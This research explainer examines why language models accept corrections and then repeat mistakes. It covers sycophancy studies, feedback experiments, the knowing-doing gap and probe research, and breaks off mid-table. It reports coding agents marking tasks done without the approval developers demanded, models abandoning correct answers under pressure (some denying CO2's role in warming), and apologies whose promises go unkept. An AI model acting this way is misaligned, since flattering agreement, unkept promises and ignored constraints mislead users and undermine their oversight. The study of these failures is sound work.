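# Why language models acknowledge a correction and then repeat the same mistake

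## What a correction changes in a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with a conversational interface, and coding agents are language models that can also edit files and run programs. People often correct these systems. The model usually agrees, often apologises, and sometimes makes the same mistake again, either in its next attempt or hours later. Here, a *correction* is a message telling the model that something it did was wrong, with or without the right answer. An *acknowledgement* is text in which the model agrees that it was wrong or promises to act differently. A *recurrence* is when the model repeats the corrected mistake.

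Because of how a language model produces text, its apology is much weaker evidence than a person's that it has understood the correction.

### How a model writes a reply

Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rare word or a punctuation mark. The *context* is all the text the model reads when it produces its next token, including its own earlier replies. The *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that training has fixed and determine how the model responds to a context. The model uses the context *c* and weights *θ* to compute a probability *p*(*t* | *c*, *θ*) for every token *t* in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token, usually by a random draw that favours the probable ones, and adds it to the end of the context. This process repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of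 the reply. Reasoning models, which write out extended working before they answer, produce that working the same way.

An example in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, shows one turn of the loop. A user asks for the Latin for "ant" and offers three lettered options. The programmer has already begun the model's reply with "The answer is (" and limited the model to a single token. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues the sentence, although it did not write the opening, with "C", for Formicidae. The opening strongly influenced that output, because a letter is by far the most likely thing to follow three lettered options and an open bracket.

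A language model receives a chat as one sequence of tokens, with markers showing the role behind each part. System messages hold the operator's standing instructions, and user messages hold what the person typed. Assistant messages are the model's earlier replies, and tool messages carry the output of programs the model has run. Anthropic trains Claude on alternating user and assistant turns, and the model generates each new message from the ones before it.

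The interface is *stateless*, meaning it keeps no record between requests, so the programmer normally sends the whole history every time. An option in beta avoids this by letting the server hold a conversation for a few minutes. The programmer can also invent part of the history. Since the Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic no longer lets programmers write the start of the final reply, as one did in the ant example, but according to its *Prompting best practices* they can still insert assistant messages earlier in the conversation. The model processes the same tokens whether Claude wrote an apology or a programmer pasted it in.

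A coding agent's context fills quickly, so a one-line correction sits among a great deal of text that the user never wrote and mostly never saw. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the context holds the user's instructions, the files the agent reads, its responses and, according to Anthropic, content that never appears in the user's terminal. A *session* is one continuous conversation or agent run, and its context does not carry over to the next session unless something saves it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from public repositories, with about 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or nearly nine tool calls per prompt.

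### What the correction adds

Suppose a user objects that the agent has left temporary files behind. The software appends this message, *m*, to the context. The model previously computed *p*(*t* | *c*, *θ*) and now computes *p*(*t* | *c* + *m*, *θ*). The context has grown by a few dozen tokens, and the weights are unchanged. In *The Narrative Continuity Test*, a conceptual paper on whether an AI system remains the same interlocutor over time, Natangelo (2025) emphasizes that users cannot alter the weights during a conversation and that what looks like learning is text placed in the prompt. Natangelo considers this part of the reason a correction does not become "a standing disposition". A company can change the weights afterwards by further training, or fine-tuning, but that happens outside the conversation.

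Corrections can still help. A model follows any instruction by using the text in its context, and a clear correction can take the right action from improbable to very probable, though not certain. As an invented example, suppose a correction leaves a 5% chance of the old mistake on each later task, and the tasks are independent. Over 20 tasks, the chance of at least one recurrence is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A user who sees the mistake recur once may well conclude that the model ignored the correction, even though it worked on the other 19 tasks.

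The same loop produces the acknowledgement. An apology and a promise are very likely to follow a message that points out a mistake, partly because training rewards agreeable replies. No step in the loop checks whether the promise will hold, and the loop stores it only in the context, where it has some effect on later tokens, as all the other text there does. But writing "I'll delete temporary files from now on" and issuing the delete command forty tool calls later are separate predictions from different contexts, so a model can write the promise and never issue the command.

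*Strange Habits of LLMs* (deeptanshu, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a developer was using ChatGPT to fix a bug in an app. Within a single reply, the model wrote what it should not do, did it, wrote "oops" and tried again with the same error, five times in all. The developer suggests that this happened because the model cannot delete a token once it has written it, training had made the wrong token very probable, and each failed attempt added another copy of the wrong pattern to the context. This explanation is plausible, and experiments have since tested parts of it, but it is one person's interpretation of one reply.

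### The temporary files

For example, a user might ask a coding agent to fix a bug in how a program reads dates. The agent creates a test script and a log file while testing, fixes the bug and reports success. The user finds the leftover files and tells the agent to delete its temporary files before finishing. The agent agrees and removes them, but it leaves new temporary files in the folder after the next task.

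In 2025 Anthropic told developers that its Claude 4 models may create files as a scratchpad while they work on code, that this can improve the results, and that developers who dislike it can add an instruction to clean up at the end. So a developer who corrects an agent for leaving these files behind is asking it to add a cleanup step, not to stop creating them. That step comes at the end of the task, when the bug is fixed and the agent is most likely to write a closing summary.

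The cause of a recurrence depends on when it happens. If the files reappear after the very next task, the correction and the promise were both still in the recent context. The agent had this information and did not act on it, so forgetting does not explain the mistake.

The agent might instead clean up after the first three tasks and leave files behind after the tenth. By then the correction may still be in the context, with tens of thousands of tokens after it, or it may be gone. Every model has a maximum context length, and the software has to drop or condense older text to stay under it. Natangelo points out that plain truncation removes the oldest text, regardless of its importance.

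Each Claude Code session starts with a fresh context window, so yesterday's correction is absent unless the user wrote it into a rule file (a text file of standing instructions that the agent reads at the start) or the agent saved a note. Anthropic advises users to add a rule when they notice they are typing the same correction as last session. It also warns that Claude treats such files as "context, not enforced configuration". The saved rule is more text for the model to read, and the agent can fail to follow it just as it failed to follow the original message.

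For the clean-up rule to last, a whole series of things has to go right:

1. The model has to interpret the correction properly. "Your temporary files" covers the scripts the agent made for its own use, including next week's, and does not cover the user's folder of logs.
2. The next attempt has to use it.
3. The agent has to go on obeying it many turns later, when other work has filled the context.
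4. Before the session ends, something has to save the rule where a later session can reach it.
5. A later session has to find the rule when it is relevant, which may mean picking it out from hundreds of other notes.
6. With the rule back in the context, the agent has to delete the files.

A failure at any step looks the same to the user, who sees files in a folder. Interpretation is easy to overlook because a model can follow a correction literally and miss the reason for it. In Natangelo's hypothetical medical example, a user has favism, an inherited condition in which certain drugs destroy red blood cells, and rejects the model's suggestion of aspirin for that reason. The model stops recommending aspirin but then proposes nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic that carries the same kind of warning, so the user is no safer.

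### How often people have to correct a model

The broadest figures come from *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of 249,834 conversations that people had with Claude on its website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. It found friction in 49.7% of them, counting anything that slowed the user's progress, from a vague request to a false answer. Of the conversations with friction, the model alone caused it in 38.6% and the user alone in 19.4%. In the remaining 42.0%, both contributed, typically when an underspecified request led the model to a wrong interpretation. The model was therefore the sole source of friction in about 19% of all conversations and at least a contributor in about 40%.

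When users challenged the model's reasoning, 81.5% of the conversations were productive, meaning that the friction led to clarification, a better result or some learning. The figure was 76.8% when they corrected a factual error. Rewording a request without changing its substance worked less well, and 19.8% of those cases were outright unproductive. A challenge may help more because it adds new information to the context, while a rewording mostly repeats what is there. But people who can challenge a model's reasoning probably also know more about the subject, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

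The researchers never saw the conversations. A model answered their questions about each one, and they received only totals by category. They had tested each question on ten public conversations, starting from 56% agreement with their own labels, and revised it until the model's answers matched. Anthropic (2026), which ran the analysis for them, reports that some questions that worked on public conversations produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. The rough order of the percentages is therefore more reliable than their exact values. The study also counted a conversation as "productive" if the user made progress, and did not measure whether the corrected mistake returned twenty messages later or the next day.

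It also left out coding agents, where users object far more often. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues gathered up to September 2026, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. At that rate, a session of ten prompts would contain about five objections. The 49.7% above is a share of conversations rather than prompts, so the two figures are not comparable.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what those objections are about. It covers 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, over a quarter of them from an earlier release of SWE-chat, and identifies 16,118 episodes in which a developer's objection revealed a breakdown. The most common type of breakdown, at 38.33%, was the violation of an explicit constraint. Some agents kept marking tasks as done without the approval the developer had demanded, even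 after repeated objections, which is the same problem as with the temporary files.

The model that labelled the episodes attributed 36.49% of them to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received, and only 4.30% to the loss of earlier context. These labels are shaky because they matched expert judgement 72% of the time and the larger category was partly a catch-all. Still, the gap is wide, which suggests that within a session, losing earlier text is a smaller problem than failing to act on text that is still there.

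Corrections did work, as far as the logs show. Only 1,504 episodes (9.33%) ended in a visible fix, because developers report failures more readily than they confirm successes. Of those fixes, 91.49% came after the developer pushed back, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 2.99%. Breakdowns per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share that involved broken constraints grew. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards code that passes its tests, and that obedience to a developer's stated wishes is harder to score.

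A session was also more likely to contain a breakdown if the previous session in the same repository had contained one (51.9% versus 33.6%). The same kind of breakdown tended to return, most strongly for wrong paths and malformed commands. Difficult projects and exacting developers must account for some of this, because the code and the person stay the same between sessions. But we would also expect mistakes to return if a correction existed only in the context of the session where it was given. An agent could then type a wrong path on Monday, accept the correction, and type the same wrong path on Tuesday.

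## Agreeing with a correction and using it

### Why models agree so readily

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to stop leaving log files in the project folder, but another program created the files. The agent may well apologise and promise to clean up in future, in the same words it would use if the files were its own. *Sycophancy* is the tendency of a language model to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. The United Nations University distinguishes progressive sycophancy, in which a model replaces a wrong answer with the right one because the user objected, from regressive sycophancy, in which it gives up a right answer for the same reason. The reply can open identically in both cases, so a user who does not already know the answer cannot tell which has happened.

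Training is part of the cause. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to behave as an assistant. In one common method, people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one, the developer fits a scoring system (a *reward model*) to their choices, and the assistant learns to produce replies that score well. TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), an article based on a technology podcast, reports that Anthropic researchers examined such choices in 2023 and found that raters were more likely to favour replies that matched the user's stated views. They also found that both raters and reward models sometimes scored a convincing, agreeable answer above a correct one.

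Even a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. In an invented example, raters compare two replies to a mistaken objection, one that gives in and one that politely stands firm. If they choose the first 60% of the time, a standard reward model scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training that maximises this score, with a penalty of strength β for departing from the model's earlier behaviour, multiplies the odds of giving in by e^(0.41/β). With β = 0.1, the odds rise nearly sixtyfold, and a model that initially gave in 50% of the time now does so about 98% of the time.

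OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to roll it back three days later because it had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The company believed that several changes, including the addition of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened a reward signal that limited sycophancy.

Training for a pleasant tone can have a similar effect. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer. The warm versions made more factual errors than the originals and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), a test of 17 models, found that alignment tuning, the training that shapes a model into an assistant, increased sycophancy. Larger models and models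 trained to reason were less sycophantic.

### Giving up a right answer

UNESCO and University College London presented a test of regressive sycophancy at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers about climate science from 15 models. They first simply disagreed, then claimed expertise, and finally offered fabricated evidence. Every model gave way, and some denied that carbon dioxide is the main cause of global warming.

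About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement, so most of the reversals needed neither a claim of authority nor any evidence. The figure leaves out the answers that didn't change, so it is not the share of correct answers that the models abandoned.

Chatbots take longer to accept absurd claims. In work presented at EMNLP, a major conference on language AI, researchers from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M University got chatbots to affirm obvious falsehoods, such as that the Earth is flat, by pushing repeatedly. TWiT recounts that the models refused at first and gave in after a few turns. In a related preprint, another AI system played a persistent, mistaken user for up to 25 turns, and the model being tested had conceded in more of the conversations by the later checkpoints.

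Models also differ in how often they accept a repeated falsehood. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a test of seven models that affirmed one in between 0.08% and 12.3% of their responses. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement. However, few real users would keep repeating a false claim for long. *FIGS* (2026) criticises multi-turn tests for their extreme and repetitive questioning, and introduces a benchmark of 500 more varied scenarios.

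Newer models may be less likely to accept mistaken corrections. The University of Cincinnati notes that AI companies have made substantial changes since its researchers ran their study. In November 2026 the podcast host Mikah Sargent challenged GPT-6, on a high thinking setting, three times on each of two facts, more forcefully each time. The model kept its correct answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia and that 51 is not prime. In its last reply about Canberra it apologised for the back-and-forth but did not change its answer, which is the right way to handle a mistaken correction.

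The model yielded more on a question of judgement than on the two questions of fact. Sargent described a made-up quarrel over a cancelled birthday dinner, and the model blamed the friend who had cancelled. After two objections that added no facts about the dinner, it blamed that friend "only slightly". These three examples are only anecdotal evidence, and the climate results came out in the same month, so it would be premature to call the problem solved.

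### Taking back an answer without being asked

Pressure cannot explain every admission, because models sometimes retract an answer when nobody has objected. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) studies these cases in three small models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo 2 7B. It leaves out reasoning models, which often retract answers as they work.

Yang and Jia used questions that tend to draw wrong answers, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City." A model might reply "Hillary Clinton". In separate conversations, they asked the same model where Clinton was born and what her profession was. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies contradicted it, so the model had the knowledge to catch every mistake in the test. Then they put the question and the wrong answer in the context and let the model continue writing.

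The models retracted between 1.5% and 26% of these wrong answers, depending on the model and the type of question. Between 77% and 99% of the answers they retracted were wrong, compared with about half of all answers in the test sets.

To find out why retractions were so rare, Yang and Jia examined the models' *hidden states*, the numbers a model computes at each token to predict the next one. They collected the hidden states that followed right and wrong answers to 2,400 questions from three unrelated datasets. They then trained a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of these numbers fitted to separate right answers from wrong ones. They call the resulting score the model's internal belief about its answer, though the term implies nothing about experience.

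The probe was poor at telling whether the models' own answers were right or wrong, but much better at predicting which ones the model would retract. A model could therefore give the correct birthplace when asked directly, yet be in an internal state typical of a correct answer while writing "Hillary Clinton".

Yang and Jia then manipulated the belief to see whether it caused the retractions. For each layer of the network, they averaged the hidden states after right answers (*h*⁺) and after wrong answers (*h*⁻) and took the difference, *v* = *h*⁺ − *h*⁻. At the last token of a new answer, they added *αv* to the hidden state or subtracted it, where *α* sets the size of the change. Subtracting *αv*, which moves the state towards "wrong", made the models retract more than 70% of all their answers, including correct ones. Adding it, which moves the state towards "right", reduced retractions to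 almost zero.

Part of this effect arises because the push towards "wrong" makes the model keep writing. On the birthplace questions, Llama normally stopped straight after its answer 74% of the time, so it had no chance to take the answer back. The push cut that to 0.2%, and the model went on to add details, such as a birthplace, that could expose the error. Yang and Jia also made the model continue without the push, by adding the word "is" after its answer. Llama then took back 57% of its wrong answers on these questions instead of 26%, but adding "is" did not help on questions that named a parent and asked for their celebrity child. The push also changed the information that later tokens drew from the answer, and copying that changed information into a model that had not been pushed reproduced most of the effect.

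A model can retract an answer without finding a better one. When Yang and Jia applied the push at the point where Llama had made an error in a school mathematics problem, the model then reached the right result in only 20% of cases. Fine-tuning raised the share of wrong answers that Llama retracted to 85% on one set of questions and 90% on the other, and it brought the probe's readings closer to the truth.

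An acknowledgement can therefore come from the user's objection, from the model's internal assessment of its answer, or from both. How much it tells the user depends on how often the model would have agreed anyway:

odds(wrong | agrees) = odds(wrong) × P(agrees | wrong) / P(agrees | right)

Suppose a model agrees with 95% of objections to wrong answers and 80% of objections to right ones. It is then only about 1.2 times as likely to agree when the objection is correct, so its apology is almost worthless as evidence of who is right. If it agreed with only 10% of the mistaken objections, the ratio would be 9.5 and the apology would be much stronger evidence. These numbers are invented, but the climate test suggests that many models are closer to the first case than users assume. An unprompted retraction is better evidence because the model can't simply be agreeing with an objection. Apologies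 and retractions both concern the answer already given, so finding out whether the model can use the correction requires checking its next attempt.

### Whether the next answer improves

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models close to the best feedback they could arrange and counted the mistakes that remained. A *solver* model attempts a problem. If it fails, a feedback model explains where the attempt went wrong. The feedback model has the true answer and, for some tasks, the full worked solution. The solver keeps trying, with the problem, all its earlier answers and all the feedback in its context, until it succeeds or has had ten rounds of feedback. A filter replaces the final answer with "[masked]" wherever the feedback gives it away, so the solver has to use the explanation rather than copy the answer.

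The experiment compared three grades of feedback, from lowest to highest: a bare statement that the answer was wrong, an explanation that the model being tested wrote after seeing the correct answer, and an explanation that GPT-4.1 mini wrote. The models tested were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with and without extended thinking), all released between December 2024 and April 2025. They worked on nine kinds of task, including competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge and long multiplication.

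Jiang and colleagues measured the share of problems solved by each round. This share cannot fall, because the solver keeps every correct answer and is not challenged on it again. In an ordinary chat, a user can question a correct answer, and the model can replace it with a wrong one.

Feedback made the models more accurate, and better feedback helped more. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% with explanations from GPT-4.1 mini and about 47% when told only that its answer was wrong. Both Claude models became nearly perfect at five-digit multiplication. But most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and accuracy then levelled off.

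They leveled off below what Jiang and colleagues call the *target accuracy*, the score of an ideal solver that uses all the feedback it receives. To calculate it, they sort the remaining failures by cause. An ideal solver would solve all of these problems except those where the feedback was wrong or unclear, or the problem itself was ambiguous, which it could not be expected to solve. For example, if a solver had finished 80% of the problems and three quarters of its failures came despite sound feedback, the target would be 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 95%.

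Even the best solvers ended 15 to 25 points below the target on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap there amounts to about five to seven problems. The exact gaps are also dated, because current models solve far more such problems at the first attempt.

Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify why the two Claude versions never solved certain problems. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of these failures, depending on the task, to *feedback resistance*, meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but the solver still failed to use it. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. Despite its name, the category also seems to include problems that were simply too hard. In one task, the solvers had to multiply ordinary-looking numbers using the rules of base 16, and none got more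 than 20% right after ten rounds. They may have understood the feedback but been unable to carry out the calculation.

The failures on multiple-choice questions are harder to excuse. A solver that never repeated a rejected answer would get any four-option question right by its fourth attempt, even if it knew nothing about the subject. The models often returned to the same one or two options, although those options had already been marked wrong in the context.

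Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for the resistance and rejected them:

- Overconfidence would predict that solvers cling to the answers they gave with the highest probability. On the multiplication task, initial confidence had no significant relation to final accuracy.
- Familiarity might make a model hold on to what it learned in training. But the popularity of a question's subject, measured by Wikipedia page views, showed no consistent relation to success.
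- Problems that needed more reasoning steps did not produce noticeably more resistance.
- Particular questions might be to blame, but different models got stuck on different ones.

They also tried to force more varied answers. Making token sampling more random with each round helped little, because it spread the solver's guesses over too many possible answers. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed worked better, but the models still fell short of the target. These results don't establish the cause. One candidate is contextual drag, in which a failed attempt biases the next one, since every retry in this design had all the earlier failures in its context.

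### The case that feedback works

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue for the value of user feedback, using newer models. They took 500 difficult user requests with good answers from OpenAI's o3, and had another model insert one error in each answer in four different ways. The model might swap cause and effect, leave out a crucial detail, replace a name, or reverse a condition in code. In one example, an instruction to delete inactive accounts from a database becomes an instruction to delete all accounts.

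A second model then revised each faulty answer, once with simulated user feedback and once with only a request to improve it. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 95.6% of the planted errors with feedback and 86.3% without. The smaller, Qwen3 8B, fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without. The smaller model gained far more in percentage points, but feedback removed a similar proportion of the errors each model had left unfixed without it, about 68% for the larger model and 61% for the smaller.

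Feedback from real conversations also raised the large model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%. These figures are less certain because the model that judged success agreed well with human annotators on the planted errors, but only slightly better than chance would predict on real conversations.

This result conflicts less with *Feedback Friction* than it seems to, because the two studies gave models different tasks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues put small errors into otherwise good answers, so the reviser mostly had to find and fix one detail. Jiang and colleagues used problems that the solver had already failed on its own, and did not show it the answer. A correction works well when the model can already do the task and needs to know where the error is, and less well when the mistake reflects something the model cannot do.

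Don-Yehiya and colleagues also explain why earlier research undervalued user feedback. That research often asked a model to choose between a revision made with feedback and one made without it. Don-Yehiya's team ran the same comparison on planted errors that the large model had fixed only with feedback. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the corrected answer just 54.6% of the time, and only 34% of the time in real conversations. Developers who used such a judge to choose training examples would often discard the answer that used the correction.

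### Being told "wrong" and being told what is right

A user who writes "No, it's Canberra" both rejects an answer and supplies another. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated these two parts. He asked Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, 200 trivia questions, and it got 119 right and 81 wrong. He then continued the same conversations, varying only the user's next message.

| The user's next message | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
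|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the answer | 2 | 8 |
| Says it is wrong, with no alternative | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Says it is wrong and states the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Says it is wrong and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

When told only "I think that's wrong," the model changed about six right answers to wrong ones for every mistake it corrected. When given the right answer, with or without an objection, it corrected most of its mistakes. It also appeared to lose 15 right answers in that condition, but most of these are scoring errors. Giving the model a wrong answer was nearly as effective at making it abandon right ones. Oddly, this happened more often when the wrong answer was a plain statement than when it was part of an objection.

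When Tran kept asking again, the model had corrected only two of the 81 mistakes by the fifth turn and three by the tenth. It corrected none when given only the original question in a new chat, so the earlier conversation was not why the errors persisted. When allowed to abstain, the model declined to answer 94% of the questions it had got wrong, but also 62% of those it had got right, and it still got the rest of the first group wrong. When the user supplied the right answer, the model corrected 75% to 95% of the same mistakes, depending on the wording. Tentative suggestions worked about as well as firm ones.

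Tran fixed the procedure and a 15% threshold in advance, then repeated the test on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 32B. On each model, every message that lacked the answer repaired less than 15% of the persistent errors, while giving the right answer repaired at least 71% by the main scoring method. That method overstates Mistral's repairs, because Mistral sometimes repeated the user's answer only to reject it. When a model read and scored the replies instead, the share of Mistral's errors repaired by a plain statement of the answer fell from 72% to 55%.

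Evidence had much the same effect as a statement from the user. A sentence from a reference document fixed 67% to 76% of the errors if it contained the answer, and 2% to 12% if it did not.

There is a simple reason why "wrong" achieves so little. If a model gives probability *p*(*a*₀) to its first answer and learns only that this answer is wrong, ideal reasoning would divide that probability among the remaining answers in proportion:

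*p*(*a* | not *a*₀) = *p*(*a*) / (1 − *p*(*a*₀))

Suppose a model gives 70% probability to a wrong answer, 10% to the right one and 20% to all others. If a correction only rules out the wrong answer, using it perfectly raises the right answer's probability to just 33%. If the model never learned the fact, that probability may start near zero and stay there. An explanation of the mistake rules out more answers, which is consistent with the 27-point advantage that explanations gave Llama 4 Maverick on AIME.

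It also fits the Claude conversations that Shao and colleagues analysed, where challenging the model's reasoning helped more than rewording the request. Repeating a mistake may also entrench it. Tran tracked a probe similar to Yang and Jia's, and its reading moved towards "correct" when Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B repeated a wrong answer. The pattern did not hold reliably in four other models.

A model that adopts whatever answer the user supplies will look excellent at taking corrections if the user is always right. A model should accept good corrections and refuse bad ones, and at least one model in Tran's tests came close to doing so. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave up only 8 of its roughly 140 right answers when the user objected and proposed a false one. It accepted the right answer for 50 of the 60 or so questions it had got wrong. The objections were worded the same way in both cases, so the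 model's own knowledge must have affected which suggestions it accepted.

All of this concerns short factual questions, where supplying the right answer is enough to fix the mistake. In the temporary files example, "you left a mess again" gives the agent little information, while "delete `test_dates.py` and `debug.log`" specifies the right action and will probably get those two files deleted. After the next task the files will have different names, and the agent will have to apply the correction without being told which ones to delete.

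## Stating the right action and taking another

When asked what it must do before finishing a task, a coding agent will probably answer correctly that it must delete its temporary files. It may then finish the next task without deleting any. This is an example of the *knowing-doing gap*, the difference between how often a model states or encodes the right action and how often it takes it. A model encodes the right action when researchers can recover it from the numbers inside the network, even if the model never writes it.

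The term "knowing-doing gap" entered language-model research through studies of games. In 2024, Paglieri and colleagues and Ruoss and colleagues tested models in simple game worlds, and both groups attributed the models' poor play to this gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models could describe a task or the consequences of a move but could not turn that knowledge into good moves. At tic-tac-toe, leading models of the time barely beat an opponent that played at random.

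Other researchers have since used the term more loosely. *PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to small models that search scientific papers. Such a model may work out that the answer is in a different section and then run the same search again. The paper assumes that the gap causes these loops but does not measure the gap. Schmied's team measured it on a problem where a formula gives the right action at every step.

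### A rule the model could recite

In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, a player chooses among several buttons. Each gives random rewards around its own fixed average, which the player does not know. With each press, the player either uses a button that has given good rewards so far or learns more about another one. A player who settles too early on a decent button may never find the best one.

The *upper confidence bound* rule, or UCB, gives each button *i* a score and presses the one with the highest:

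UCBᵢ = *x̄*ᵢ + √(2 ln *t* / *n*ᵢ)

Here *x̄*ᵢ is the button's average reward so far, *n*ᵢ is the number of times the player has pressed it, and *t* is the total number of presses. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the player learns more about the button. An untried button has an infinite bonus, so the rule tries every button once before it repeats any. In this invented example, the player has pressed three buttons ten times in all:

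| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 6 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 1.78 |
| Green | 4 | 0.3 | 1.07 | 1.37 |
| Blue | 0 | unknown | infinite | infinite |

The rule presses blue. A player who sticks with the best button so far presses red.

Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, to write down the UCB rule, compute the scores and act on them. It played 64 games of 50 presses each. The researchers counted a calculation as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, because the model often got the exact arithmetic wrong. They classed a press as optimal if the model chose the button with the highest score (blue in the example), greedy if it chose the best of the buttons already tried (red), and neither otherwise (green).

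The model's calculations were correct 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed the optimal button only 21% of the time and the greedy one 58% of the time, though the greedy figure is 64% in the paper's introduction.

These figures measure a narrower failure than the term suggests. Once the model has tried every button, the best button it has tried is also the best overall, so pressing it counts as optimal. A press can therefore count as greedy only while some button is untried. The model repeatedly gave an untried button the top score but pressed one it had already tried.

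A sample transcript also raises doubt about whether the model knew the right action. After 11 presses, Gemma2 gave the untried buttons infinite scores and noted that it would explore them later. It then wrote that green had the highest score, at about 1.47, and pressed green. The scoring method counts such a calculation as correct because it includes the infinite scores. But the model wrongly concluded that green scored highest, then acted on that conclusion. UCB is a textbook algorithm, so a model can recite it without being able to apply it. A stricter test would ask the model to name the button that UCB selects and compare that answer with its press.

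Gemma2 27B did much better, nearly matching UCB, when the software made it try every button once at the start. This suggests that the model could choose well among buttons whose rewards it had seen, and that its main weakness was exploration.

The smallest model, Gemma2 2B, tended to repeat the most frequent action in its history, a cruder problem that resembles a recurring mistake. When the researchers filled its history with up to 100 repetitions of a single action, it chose that action 96% of the time, even though the history also contained an action that had a higher reward. Gemma2 27B did so only 14% of the time.

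### What reinforcement learning changed

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model on the results of its own attempts. Schmied's team had the 2B and 9B models write out their reasoning and press a button, then adjusted the weights so that reasoning and actions that earned more reward became more likely. In games with ten buttons, the 2B model tried about 40% of them before training and about half afterwards. An extra point of reward for each new button raised this to 70%. In a separate round of training on tic-tac-toe, the 2B model's average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where a loss counts as −1 and a win as 1.

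Training also reduced copying. When the history held ten repetitions or fewer, the 2B model's share of copied actions fell from 70% to 35%, but the share stayed high when there were many repetitions.

Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is indirect. They measured the gap only on the 27B model, which they did not train on the bandits, and not on the smaller models they did train. Training clearly improved the smaller models' actions, but it may have done so by making them act on correct reasoning more often or by improving the reasoning itself.

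### Information that a model holds but does not use

In a clinical study from March 2026, *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues looked for knowledge inside the network. They gave 400 short patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed action, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous. In its answers, the model flagged 65 of these (45.1%), along with 40 of the 256 benign cases.

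The researchers then trained linear probes, like those Yang and Jia used to study retractions, to distinguish hazardous from benign cases using the model's hidden states. The best probe had an *AUROC* of 98.2%, which means it would score a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen benign one 98.2% of the time. Guessing would yield 50%.

Basu and colleagues subtract 45.1 from 98.2 and report a gap of 53 percentage points. The subtraction means little because 45.1 is the percentage of hazards caught, while 98.2 is a measure of ranking. A fairer comparison uses the probe's accuracy, which was 96.25% on 400 cases, or 15 errors. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, the probe would have caught 129 of 144, or about 90%, compared with 45.1%.

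The figure for the model's answers is also too low. The scoring software searched for fixed phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent advice addressed to a care coordinator. With a better list of phrases, the share of hazards caught rose to 72.9%. On these figures, the probe still beats the model's answers by at least about 17 points, roughly a third of the reported gap.

It is less clear that this gap consists of knowledge. Hazards made up 66% of the cases that a physician wrote for the study and only 6% of those taken from real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only which set a case came from would score an AUROC of about 83%. A probe on the first layer, where the network has done little processing, reached 96%, so much of the signal may lie in the wording of the cases. The probe was also trained on the physicians' verdicts, while the model received no such examples.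 Its success shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the rest of the network can use it.

Basu's team tested this by changing the signal in four ways and checking whether the answer changed. The first method used Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts, and adjusted the 20 concepts most related to each hazard. The other three changed hidden states in Qwen. One of these held 20 hazard-related features at the levels typical of hazards the model had caught. The remaining two added a direction to the hidden state, computed as the average difference between caught and missed hazards, much as Yang and Jia did with right and wrong answers. The table gives the best result for each method.

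| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Holding hazard features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
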